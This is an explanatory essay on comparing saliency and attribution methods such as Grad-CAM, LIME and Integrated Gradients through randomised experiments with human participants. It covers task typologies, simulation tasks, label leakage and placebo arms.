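# Comparing saliency and attribution methods in controlled A/B experiments with people

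## Attribution methods, human tasks and A/B experiments

An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as the pixels or patches of a photograph or the words of a text, by its importance to a machine-learning model's output. A saliency map displays these scores over the input, usually as a heatmap on an image or as highlighting on text. Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model, and clinicians use them to help decide how much to rely on a model's analysis of a scan.

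There are many of these methods, and two of them can give different maps for the same model and input. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 papers on saliency methods and interviewed nine people who use them. The interviewees had mostly picked a method because it was popular or familiar. A more principled way to choose is to give different groups of people maps from different methods and measure which group does better. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule for when this kind of test is suitable and when it is better to watch people at work. Understanding the rule requires knowing what the methods compute, what an A/B experiment is, and what the rule's proposers mean by a "task".

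### Four methods and one photograph

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They treat a network as a function $F$ that takes $n$ numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1. For an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$, an attribution is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The baseline represents the absence of anything to recognise, and for photographs it is usually a black image. Some methods use no baseline, and some score patches instead of pixels, but all output a set of numbers for one class, such as "tiger cat".

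*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compares several methods on a photograph of a cat and a dog, using image classifiers that can recognise the cat as "tiger cat" and the dog as "boxer". A user can therefore ask which parts of the same picture support each label.

**Grad-CAM** works on convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to be parts of objects but the grid still preserves their position. Write $y^c$ for the network's score for class $c$, and $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, with $Z$ cells. The method first computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell, that is, how fast the score would change if the value in that cell changed slightly.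 It averages these gradients into one weight per map, and then adds up the maps according to their weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it because negative values probably belong to other classes in the photograph. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the final grid has 14 by 14 cells, so software stretches just 196 numbers to cover the whole photograph. The result is a soft coloured blob that covers the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

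**Guided Backpropagation** comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. It follows the signal from the output all the way back to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, lets the signal through a ReLU unit only if the unit's own input was positive when the network processed the image. Guided Backpropagation adds a second condition: the signal coming back must itself be positive. If $f_i$ is the input to unit $i$ and $R_i^{\text{out}}$ is the signal that reaches it from above, the signal it passes down is

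$$R_i^{\text{in}} = \mathbb{1}[f_i > 0]\cdot \mathbb{1}[R_i^{\text{out}} > 0]\cdot R_i^{\text{out}}$$

The extra condition removes everything that would lower the activation under study. This makes the picture much cleaner, but the result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues point out. On the cat-and-dog photograph, the method draws fine detail at the full resolution of the image, but the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of map together to get one that is both detailed and specific to the class, and the combined map highlights the stripes on the cat.

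*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, which changes the network's input and records the output. It needs no access to the inside of the network.

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run every copy through the network and record its score for "tiger cat".
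4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are present, and let copies close to the original count for more.
5. Keep only the $K$ most useful superpixels. Their coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$, with at most $K$ non-zero weights, that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

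where $f$ is the network's score, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros that records which superpixels it contains, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The picture resembles a collage: the chosen superpixels keep their colours and the rest turns grey. Ribeiro and colleagues show a network's explanation for "electric guitar" on a photograph of an acoustic one, with $K = 10$, and the surviving patches include the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand. Since the copies are random, two runs on the same image can give different collages. The method was also slow by comparison, at about ten minutes per image for a large network in 2016, whereas Grad-CAM needs one pass forward and part of a pass back.

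**Integrated Gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs a defect in plain gradients. Their example is a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies by the distance:

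$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which is the correct value. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. For the cat and dog, it would fade the photograph in from black, compute the gradient of the "tiger cat" score at each stage, and give each pixel a total. Sundararajan and colleagues display the result by scaling the brightness of each original pixel by its total, so that important pixels stay bright and the others go dark.

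The choice of baseline affects the attributions. If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, then $x_i - x_i' = 0$ in the formula, and its attribution is zero regardless of its effect on the network's output. Boggust and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which the dark pixels mark a fracture. With the usual black baseline, the map would show the fracture as unimportant.

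The four methods produce maps that look very different. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes Grad-CAM maps as regions in warm and cold colours, LIME maps as separate sections cut out of the image, and Guided Backpropagation maps as something close to a drawing of edges. Integrated Gradients gives scattered points of light. Some of the difference comes from how the scores are drawn, not how they are computed. For retinal scans, Sundararajan and colleagues laid the same kind of scores over a grey image, with green for positive and red for negative, and the result looks quite different from their dimmed photographs. People asked which method is better can therefore easily end up judging which picture is better.

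Sundararajan and colleagues tried to show mathematically that Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets a set of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. These results support choosing it only if one accepts the axioms. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller variable. Shapley-Shubik, which averages over every order in which the variables could change, gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". If both are defensible, it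 makes sense to ask which one helps a person do a task.

### What an A/B experiment is

An A/B experiment randomly assigns people or trials to versions that differ in one respect, then compares a measured outcome across the versions. The name comes from software companies, which show one version of a page to some visitors and another to the rest. Each version is called an arm, and an experiment can have more than two. Kares and colleagues ran one with three arms. Their 166 participants, graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME and estimated how accurate an image classifier was.

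Random assignment matters because people differ. Suppose 200 people have to judge whether a classifier's predictions are reliable, and each of them chooses freely between Grad-CAM and LIME. Perhaps those with training in machine learning tend to choose LIME. If the LIME group then does better, nobody can tell whether the maps or the training made the difference. Let $Y(A)$ be the score a person would get with method A and $Y(B)$ the score the same person would get with method B. No one can observe both under the same conditions, so the experimenter compares the average in group A with the average in group B. That difference has two components:

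$$\underbrace{E[Y(A) - Y(B) \mid \text{group A}]}_{\text{effect of the method}} + \underbrace{E[Y(B) \mid \text{group A}] - E[Y(B) \mid \text{group B}]}_{\text{difference between the groups}}$$

When experimenters assign people to groups at random, the second component is zero on average. This holds for traits they have measured, such as education, and for traits nobody thought of. In any single experiment, chance can still put more of the able people in one group, but the likely size of this imbalance shrinks as the groups grow, and experimenters can estimate it statistically.

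Randomisation supports only a claim about what caused a difference in the measured outcome, among people like the participants and between these particular arms. It does not ensure that the outcome is worth measuring, and if the arms differ in colour scheme as well as in method, it cannot separate the two effects. Most of the hard decisions therefore come before participants are randomly assigned, starting with what to ask them to do.

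### Goals, objectives and tasks

Suresh and colleagues offer a vocabulary for that decision. Their paper is mainly about the people who need explanations of machine-learning models. Earlier work grouped these people by expertise ("novice", "expert") or role ("engineer", "executive") and inferred their needs from the label. Suresh and colleagues describe people's knowledge separately from their needs, since a patient and a developer may both want to find an error in the same model. They arrange the needs on three levels.

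The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model (G1) and building trust in it (G2). Suresh and colleagues believe that nobody achieves these goals directly. The level below has seven objectives, which are practical, short-term aims.

| | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | Debug or improve a model | A developer checks the model's logic against expectations |
| O2 | Ensure compliance with standards or regulations | An internal auditor reviews a system before launch |
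| O3 | Work out how to use the output in further actions | A doctor decides how much weight a diagnostic aid deserves |
| O4 | Justify or explain actions that the output influenced | A bank explains a credit decision to a customer |
| O5 | Understand how a system uses one's data | A member of the public exercises a right to privacy |
| O6 | Learn about a domain | An analyst studies what drives good performance in surgeons |
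| O7 | Contest a decision based on the output | An applicant, or the applicant's lawyer, challenges a refusal |

The lowest level has five tasks that a person can do with an explanation. The middle column below lists the objectives that Suresh and colleagues connect with each task in their discussion, and the last column gives the number of papers, out of 58 they examined, in which they found the task.

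| | Task | Serves | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Assess the reliability of a given prediction | O3, O7 | 5 |
| T2 | Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | O1, O2, O3, O7 | 8 |
| T3 | Understand the extent of the information the model uses | O4, O5 | 6 |
| T4 | Understand the influence of different factors on the output | O2, O6 | 11 |
| T5 | Understand the model's strengths and limitations | O1, O3 | 5 |

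The same task can serve different objectives. For example, a doctor who judges a particular diagnosis to be unreliable (T1) can give it less weight in choosing a treatment (O3). If a model's prediction has led to a decision against someone, that person can use the same kind of judgement as evidence that the decision should not stand (O7). An objective also usually requires several tasks. To improve a model, a developer may assess many single predictions (T1) until a pattern of weaknesses emerges (T5).

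An attribution method is most directly relevant to T4, since its scores are meant to measure the influence of each part of the input. A heatmap may also help with T1 or T2, but this is an open question for each method, which an experiment can test.

### The rule and its standing

Suresh and colleagues write that when researchers compare similar explanation techniques, such as saliency and attribution methods, tasks "may be the appropriate level of abstraction to target", because people can perform them directly and researchers can measure the result, which suits an A/B experiment. For larger systems, "it may be more appropriate to target" objectives, because participants will probably take different steps in each condition, so the findings will come from observation and conversation.

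Both halves of the passage are rightly hedged with "may". The passage illustrates a possible use of the typology, but Suresh and colleagues did not test it, for instance by comparing the same methods at the level of tasks and again at the level of objectives to see whether the results agree. The passage also doesn't specify when a technique becomes a system. A heatmap is clearly a technique and a clinical dashboard with several kinds of explanation is clearly a system, but a heatmap with a slider and a search box could be either.

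The 58 papers support the typology but not the rule. Suresh and colleagues first built the typology by open coding, a qualitative research method that involves labeling passages of text and grouping the labels until the categories stop changing. They drew on the literature about explanations and on law, education and participatory research. Then they collected the 58 papers to see how well the categories covered existing work, and at least two of the researchers coded each paper. Every category appeared in more than one paper. A few needs did not fit, such as persuading the user, which they left out because it is an aim of the company rather than of the person reading the explanation.

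By their count, debugging (O1) and justifying actions (O4) each appear in 21 of the 58 papers, while the most common task appears in 11 and the two rarest in 5. The literature is vaguest about tasks, but following the first half of the rule means running experiments on tasks, so an experimenter will often have to work out the task alone.

A low-level task can still be part of people's real work. In the same part of the paper, Suresh and colleagues criticise studies that use proxy tasks, which are simplified exercises that replace real work, the usual example being guessing what a model will output. But T1 need not be a proxy, since a radiologist who asks whether a particular prediction can be relied on is doing T1 as part of the job. The rule recommends a task small enough to measure, but doesn't specify whether the people and the setting should be real.

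### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish three kinds of evaluation by how realistic the tasks are in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that the kind of evaluation should match what a researcher claims to have achieved.

In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, a program rates the explanation without human participants, for example by altering the pixels with the highest attributions and recording how far the network's score falls. This takes few resources, and a researcher can repeat it on thousands of images.

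In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. The right answer was the one that scored 69.0% on a fresh set of web pages. The other scored 57.3%, although it had looked better on the original test data. According to the survey *Explaining Explanations* (2018), the main reason to settle for a study like this is that the intended users are hard to find.

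In *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real work with the explanation. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview, gives the example of a system that supports diagnosis. Doctors would make diagnoses with the system's help, and the researcher would compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. These studies are the most convincing and the most expensive.

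Random assignment is possible in both human-grounded and application-grounded evaluations. Doctors can be randomly assigned Grad-CAM or LIME just as crowd workers can, so an A/B experiment on a low-level task may be of either kind. In practice, both kinds are scarce. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the bibliographic database Scopus with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. A second search kept the 253 whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

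The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that passed their second search, which looked for terms including "test", "trial" and "interview" but not "study". An abstract that reports "human studies", as Grad-CAM's does, would not have passed. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the figure only to 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which only one in five evaluated with users, although that is nearly thirty times the rate Suh and colleagues found.

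Not all of the 128 studies could show which of two attribution methods is better. Thirteen do not report how many people took part. Many either asked participants only whether they found the explanation "explainable" or compared it with a plainly worse alternative.

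## Why low-level tasks suit controlled comparison

Suresh and colleagues give only a short reason for the first half of their rule, that tasks are direct and measurable. A fuller version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone in every arm performs the same operation. One person sees Grad-CAM maps and another sees LIME collages, but both answer the same question about the same photographs.
2. The experimenter can score each answer against the model's known behaviour.
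3. A trial, meaning one question and one answer, is short enough for each person to do many of them.
4. So, if the experimenter assigns people to arms at random, a difference in scores between the arms is due to the explanation.

High-level objectives are poorly suited to controlled comparison. Suppose two developers each have to improve a classifier, one with Grad-CAM and the other with LIME. One spends a day collecting photographs of cats in snow, and the other relabels part of the training data. Both classifiers may improve, but the developers did different work and there is no single answer to score.

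### A precedent in charts

Statisticians had already taken this approach to charts, which people also use for many purposes. In *Graphical Perception* (1984), Cleveland and McGill identified a set of elementary perceptual tasks people use to read quantities off a graph, such as judging a length, an angle or a position along a scale. They ranked these tasks by how accurately people perform them, and tested parts of the ranking in experiments with people. A later paper, *An experiment in graphical perception*, compared six such judgements. Two kinds of position judgement were the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, and finally area.

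A designer can use this ranking without knowing what a reader wants from the chart. If angles are harder to judge than positions, a pie chart is probably a poor way to show small differences, whether the subject is a budget or an election. A later study, quoted in lecture slides by Koop (2026), repeated the comparison of position, length and angle.

The precedent supports the first and third premises better than the second. In a chart, the right answer is the number that the designer drew. A saliency map also encodes numbers, but someone can correctly read which patch has the highest score and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do with the next photograph, for instance because the scores describe the classifier badly. An experimenter who compares attribution methods therefore has to find a right answer outside the map.

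### Turning tasks into trials

The easiest right answer to obtain is the model's own output. In **forward simulation**, a person predicts what the model will output for a given input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a careful version with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students used one of five kinds of explanation, including LIME. The test had four steps:

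1. The student studies 16 examples, with the true labels and the model's predictions.
2. The student predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student returns to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The student predicts the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the measure of how much the explanations helped.

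In **counterfactual simulation**, a person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after the input is edited. Hase and Bansal's students did this once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original prediction. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model classed it as positive. The edited version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a negative weight to "sucks". The edit kept the two positive words and replaced the negative one with a similar word, which suggests that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. With explanations from LIME or from a method that shows a similar review, five of six answers were correct, compared with three of six without explanations. One weakness of the format is that programs that edit text automatically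 often produce inputs unlike those the model would receive in use, such as "looks a funny moment".

Edits to images can be more natural. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) blurred a randomly placed rectangle, 60% as wide and as high as the picture, in each photograph. They asked participants whether the blur would change the prediction of a model that detects trains and buses, and told them that a company wanted to know how the model would cope with bad weather and worn cameras.

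To test whether people can spot wrong predictions, an experimenter shows them a photograph, the predicted label and a map, and asks whether the label is right. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel et al., 2021) describes an earlier variant in which people saw four predictions at once, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. People can often answer such questions from the photograph alone, so the experiment needs an arm without maps to measure what the maps add.

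**Estimating accuracy for a class** works differently because the answer is a number. A participant might see a classifier's predictions and saliency maps for ten photographs of buses, then estimate what percentage of all buses the classifier recognises. The score is the difference between this estimate and the classifier's accuracy on a large test set. Participants in Kares and colleagues' three-arm experiment made similar estimates.

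An experimenter can plant a bias in a model and see whether people find it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and asked people whether they trusted it before and after seeing explanations. Colin and colleagues used the same type of network and similar photographs, but asked people to predict the classifier's output. This is a better test because predictions can be scored as right or wrong. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs shown, so a participant who judged by the animal would predict its output correctly about half the time, while one who had noticed the role of the snow would do much better.

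The table below matches these formats to the five tasks in Suresh and colleagues' typology. Forward simulation is missing because it does not correspond exactly to any of the five.

| Task | Possible question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| T1: reliability of a prediction | Is this label correct? | The true label |
| T2: mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | What will this biased model output? | The output of a model with a known, planted fault |
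| T3: extent of the information used | Does the model use the applicant's age? | The outputs when only the age changes |
| T4: influence of different factors | Will this edit change the prediction? | The output for the edited input |
| T5: strengths and limitations | What share of buses does the model recognise? | Accuracy on a test set |

T1 and T4 translate well to controlled experiments, because one prediction or one edit is a natural unit and the right answer is easy to look up. T2 translates only in part. An experimenter can plant a fault and check whether people find it, but an auditor of a real system doesn't know whether there is a fault, and people can disagree about what counts as discriminatory. For T3, Suresh and colleagues have in mind a fairly complete picture of what the model uses, whereas T4 may need only the most important factors. A complete picture is feasible for a model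 that takes 12 named facts about an applicant, but for an image classifier nobody has a complete list to score answers against.

T5 is the vaguest task. "Understand model strengths and limitations" could mean estimating accuracy for each class, choosing the better of two models, or describing in words where the model fails, and these measures can give different results. Im and colleagues asked people to choose between two models meant to detect trains and buses. One had learned from mislabelled photographs and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. Some participants saw "oracle" maps, artificial maps that Im and colleagues designed to point to the right answer. When describing the models, 41.7% of this group mentioned the false alarms on cars, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no maps. Yet the group was not significantly better at saying which model would classify a particular photograph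 correctly. If Im and colleagues had used only one of these measures, their conclusion about whether the maps help with T5 would have depended on which one they chose. The sample was small, but a larger one would not solve this problem.

### How well the premises hold

People can answer the same question in different ways. Im and colleagues gave one group of participants maps only on the training examples, and another group maps on the test questions as well. In the first group, 38.9% said they had matched the test image to similar examples, compared with 5.55% in the second. Only reading the maps was described by 16.7% of the second group and no one in the first. The second group seems to have looked at each image separately, which may be why some of them missed simple patterns across the examples.

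This weakens the premise but does not refute it. If LIME leads people to compare examples and Grad-CAM leads them to study single images, that change of strategy is one way the method affects the score. The argument requires only that every arm have the same inputs, question and permitted answers. However, a difference in scores does not show how the method produced it.

Suresh and colleagues admit that it can be difficult to make the question equally fair to every method. Hase and Bansal gave everyone 16 explained examples to read at their own pace. They point out that they could have equalised reading time instead, which would favour explanations that people take in quickly. Colin and colleagues criticise earlier experimenters for simplifying some explanations to make the task easier, arguing that a method's complexity is part of what the experiment should test.

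An adjustment can easily favour one side, as a recent experiment shows. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) proposes an attribution method that scores whole shapes instead of pixels or patches. In the experiment, people saw only the part of each photograph that a method scored as most important. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured the area of MorphoSHAP's top-scoring shape, then gave each rival method its highest-scoring pixels up to the same area. This prevented any method from winning by revealing more of the picture. But the area always fitted one complete MorphoSHAP shape exactly, while the other methods could show only as many of their top pixels as fitted within it.

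**Scoring against known behaviour.** The danger here is that people can be right about the model without thinking about it. Suppose a two-class model is correct on a share $a$ of the test inputs, and a participant simply names what they believe to be the true class, correctly with probability $k$. If the participant and the model make their mistakes independently, the chance that the participant's answer matches the model's output is

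$$ka + (1-k)(1-a)$$

A participant who always knows the true class can predict the output of a 90% accurate model 90% of the time by naming that class. Hase and Bansal's review model was about 81% accurate, so a student who just named the true sentiment of ordinary reviews would have scored about 81% in forward simulation. Showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions stops knowledge of the subject from helping, because with $a = 0.5$ the formula gives one half whatever the value of $k$.

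Balancing a model's correct and incorrect predictions can make an experiment less like ordinary use. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, the review model was wrong half the time, while in ordinary use it is wrong about one time in five. Balancing can also restrict the choice of classes. To collect enough errors from a strong image classifier, Colin and colleagues had to pick two classes that it often confuses, the kit fox and the red fox. They did not balance a third experiment, on the leaves of two plant families, because they expected participants to know no botany.

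As a related safeguard, Hase and Bansal required people to make a prediction for every input. If people can skip the inputs they find difficult, an explanation that applies to only a few cases can lead to high accuracy on those few.

The clearest reason low-level tasks suit controlled comparison is that their trials are short. Colin and colleagues gave each participant three sessions, each with five training images and seven test images. Each participant finished the whole experiment in five to eight minutes, gave 21 scored answers and was paid $1.40. They put the cost of evaluating one more method at about $50 per scenario. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' experiment, the median decision time with MorphoSHAP was 6.78 seconds.

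A short trial leaves little time to learn, however. Some of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember the 16 examples by the time they had to make predictions. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at earlier examples during the test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes another solution, alternating training and test questions.

Collecting many answers from a few people is also no substitute for testing more people. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests, ten of them taken by students who were taking part a second time. These tests were spread over ten combinations of method and data, so most combinations had only three or four. Their clearest result was that LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way. On the film reviews, LIME's gain was 1 point, with an interval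 of nearly 10 either way. A method that shows the most similar known case improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, and no other method showed a clear improvement. The two main analyses made 20 comparisons, enough to expect one significant result by chance even if no method helped, so two are weak evidence.

The experiment makes a good case for using scored trials rather than participants' opinions. The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output, but these ratings did not predict whether they answered correctly. For the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

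Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that every student saw the same inputs twice, first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain could come from practice. The study had no group that saw the examples a second time without explanations, so it can't show how much. This is a serious problem for the claim that LIME helps. It is less of a problem for the claim that LIME helps more than another method, because practice should help both groups about equally and cancel out in the comparison.

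Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by testing each person in only one condition. They also added an arm with a non-informative explanation, a map of the photograph's visually striking regions computed without the classifier. If any heatmap helps people, perhaps by making them pay attention, this arm will show it. With this control, an experimenter can be fairly confident that the map's content made the difference.

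### Explanations that give away the answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed forward simulation as a task in which a person sees an input with its explanation and predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal point out that this is trivial for many methods. A LIME explanation, for example, often comes with the model's predicted probability.

Heatmaps can also reveal the classifier's label, though less openly. In the earlier photograph, people can tell which label the classifier chose by seeing whether the Grad-CAM map covers the cat or the dog, without knowing anything about how the classifier works. Guided Backpropagation's maps for the two labels are nearly identical, so they don't reveal the choice. If an experimenter left the maps visible, Grad-CAM would score far higher, but the result would be very little evidence of how well people understood the classifier. Im and colleagues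 describe an extreme case, a bird detector whose map always highlights the upper half of the image if it has found a bird and the lower half if it has not. People could score 100% by using this map without learning anything about birds or detectors.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, analyse a subtler form of this label leakage. Grad-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients all compute their scores for one chosen class. Parts of the input that count against that class get low scores, so they vanish when a display shows only the highest-scoring parts. Suppose a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the full record implies a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. If the display drops the word "denies", the chance may look more like 80%. In symbols, let $x$ be the whole input, $x_S$ the part with the highest scores for class $c$, and $F$ the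 probability of the class given what is visible. Jethani and colleagues prove that, for some methods and inputs,

$$F(c \mid x_S) > F(c \mid x)$$

The effect on an experiment depends on which class the experimenter computes the map for. When people judge whether a prediction is correct, a map for the true class can leak the right answer and make the method look more useful than it is. A map for the predicted class can make wrong predictions look well supported, and people may accept too many of them. Jethani and colleagues measured leakage with a second model instead of human readers, so their results do not show how strongly people would respond to it.

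Studies usually leave the explanation out of the test. Participants see maps on the training examples, where the output is already visible, and then predict the output for new inputs without maps. To do well, they must have learned something that applies across inputs. Hase and Bansal designed their forward test this way, as did Colin and colleagues. In counterfactual simulation, participants can see the explanation during the test because it is for the original input, and they are asked about an edited version.

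I find this reply convincing for forward simulation, but it changes what the experiment measures. A radiologist judging one prediction can see the map while deciding, and a method could help with that without teaching anything general about the model. Hase and Bansal suspect this is why their similar-case method helped in the counterfactual test, where students saw the explanations next to the inputs, but not in the forward test. For T1, an experimenter may therefore have to keep the maps visible and control the leakage another way, such as by computing every map for the predicted class and counting wrongly accepted predictions separately.

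Leakage also does not always occur. When Im and colleagues left their oracle maps visible during the test, accuracy in counterfactual simulation was 68.1%, compared with 56.9% without maps. The difference was not statistically significant, and 68.1% is far below the near-perfect score that someone who had worked out the pattern could have reached. With so few participants, a real gain of 10 or 20 points is still possible, but the result suggests that people do not always notice a clue, even one that researchers put there on purpose.

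### Recognising an object and predicting a model

Prabhakaran and colleagues call their task forward simulation, but it differs from the one above. Participants saw a heatmap and a photograph with everything outside the selected region masked, then answered "What is this object?" by choosing one of four classes or "Not sure". An answer counted as correct if it matched the photograph's true class.

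This trial tests whether people can recognise an object from part of a picture. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the background, an accurate map would highlight the snow, and a participant who saw only snow could not name the animal. A misleading map that highlighted the animal's face would get an excellent score. Maps that outline the object therefore score well whether or not the model used the object.

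The true class and the model's output are the same whenever the model is right, so on those photographs the trial cannot distinguish a participant who knows animals from one who understands the classifier. Only photographs that the classifier gets wrong can separate the two. This is a serious problem for this trial and any other experiment that scores answers against the object in the picture, but it does not affect low-level tasks in general. Prabhakaran and colleagues could have asked participants what the classifier would answer, included as many errors as correct predictions, and scored the replies against the classifier's output. To prevent leakage, they would also have had to test people on new photographs without the masks.

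## How to design a head-to-head experiment

In a hypothetical example, a wildlife charity uses a classifier that names the bird species in a photograph. The classifier is right about 90% of the time, and volunteers check its labels before the records go into a database. The charity wants to add a saliency map to each label and has to choose between Grad-CAM and LIME. In each trial of its experiment, a participant sees a photograph, the classifier's label, a reference picture of the species on the label and, in most arms, a map. The participant then judges whether the label is correct.

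### The question and the primary outcome

A testable question specifies the people, the task and the measurement. "Which map is better?" is too vague, but an experiment can answer "Do adults who know little about birds judge more labels correctly with Grad-CAM than with LIME?" The primary outcome is the measurement that answers the question, in this case the share of labels that a participant judges correctly. The share of wrong labels accepted and the share of correct labels rejected are secondary outcomes, which help to interpret the result.

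The charity has to choose the primary outcome before it collects any data, because otherwise it could pick whichever measure gives the result it prefers. Kares and colleagues, for example, measured performance in two ways, and Grad-CAM was significantly better than Guided Backpropagation on only one of them.

### Arms and contrasts

An experiment comparing Grad-CAM with LIME needs four arms: one for each method, one without maps, and one with non-informative maps as placebos, like those in Colin and colleagues' experiments. If only the two methods were compared and they tied, researchers couldn't tell whether both maps help, both are useless or both get in the way.

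| Contrast | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM minus LIME | The difference between the methods, including any difference in how their maps look |
| Grad-CAM minus no map | The whole effect of adding Grad-CAM maps |
| Placebo minus no map | The effect of having any map on the screen, such as closer attention or distraction |
| Grad-CAM minus placebo | The effect of what the Grad-CAM maps show about the classifier |

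With $G$, $P$ and $N$ for the average scores with Grad-CAM, with the placebo and with no map, the contrasts fit together:

$$\underbrace{G - N}_{\text{whole effect}} = \underbrace{(G - P)}_{\text{content of the map}} + \underbrace{(P - N)}_{\text{presence of a map}}$$

*Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 account of the experiments by Colin and colleagues, reports that their placebo made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than no explanation did. Suppose the charity's participants judge 60% of labels correctly with no map, 57% with the placebo and 66% with Grad-CAM. Compared only with the placebo, Grad-CAM seems to add 9 points, but volunteers who now work without maps would gain only 6. A method that scored between 57% and 60% would beat the placebo but make those volunteers less accurate than they are now.

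Researchers can make a placebo in several ways. One is to use maps of visually striking regions, as Colin and colleagues did. People may find these maps plausible because they often cover something interesting. Random scores are simpler, but participants may quickly see that they make no sense. A third way is to show a real explanation from a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this with explanations written by a language model, in a task where people judged how large a model's error was. Participants in every arm also saw the model's input features, its metrics and attribution scores. People were right in 45.0% of trials without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with one from another case, and these differences were not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the real explanations and to 3.90 with those from another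 case, although the second increase narrowly missed significance. Without the placebo arm, readers could have mistaken the rise in confidence for a response to the content of the explanations.

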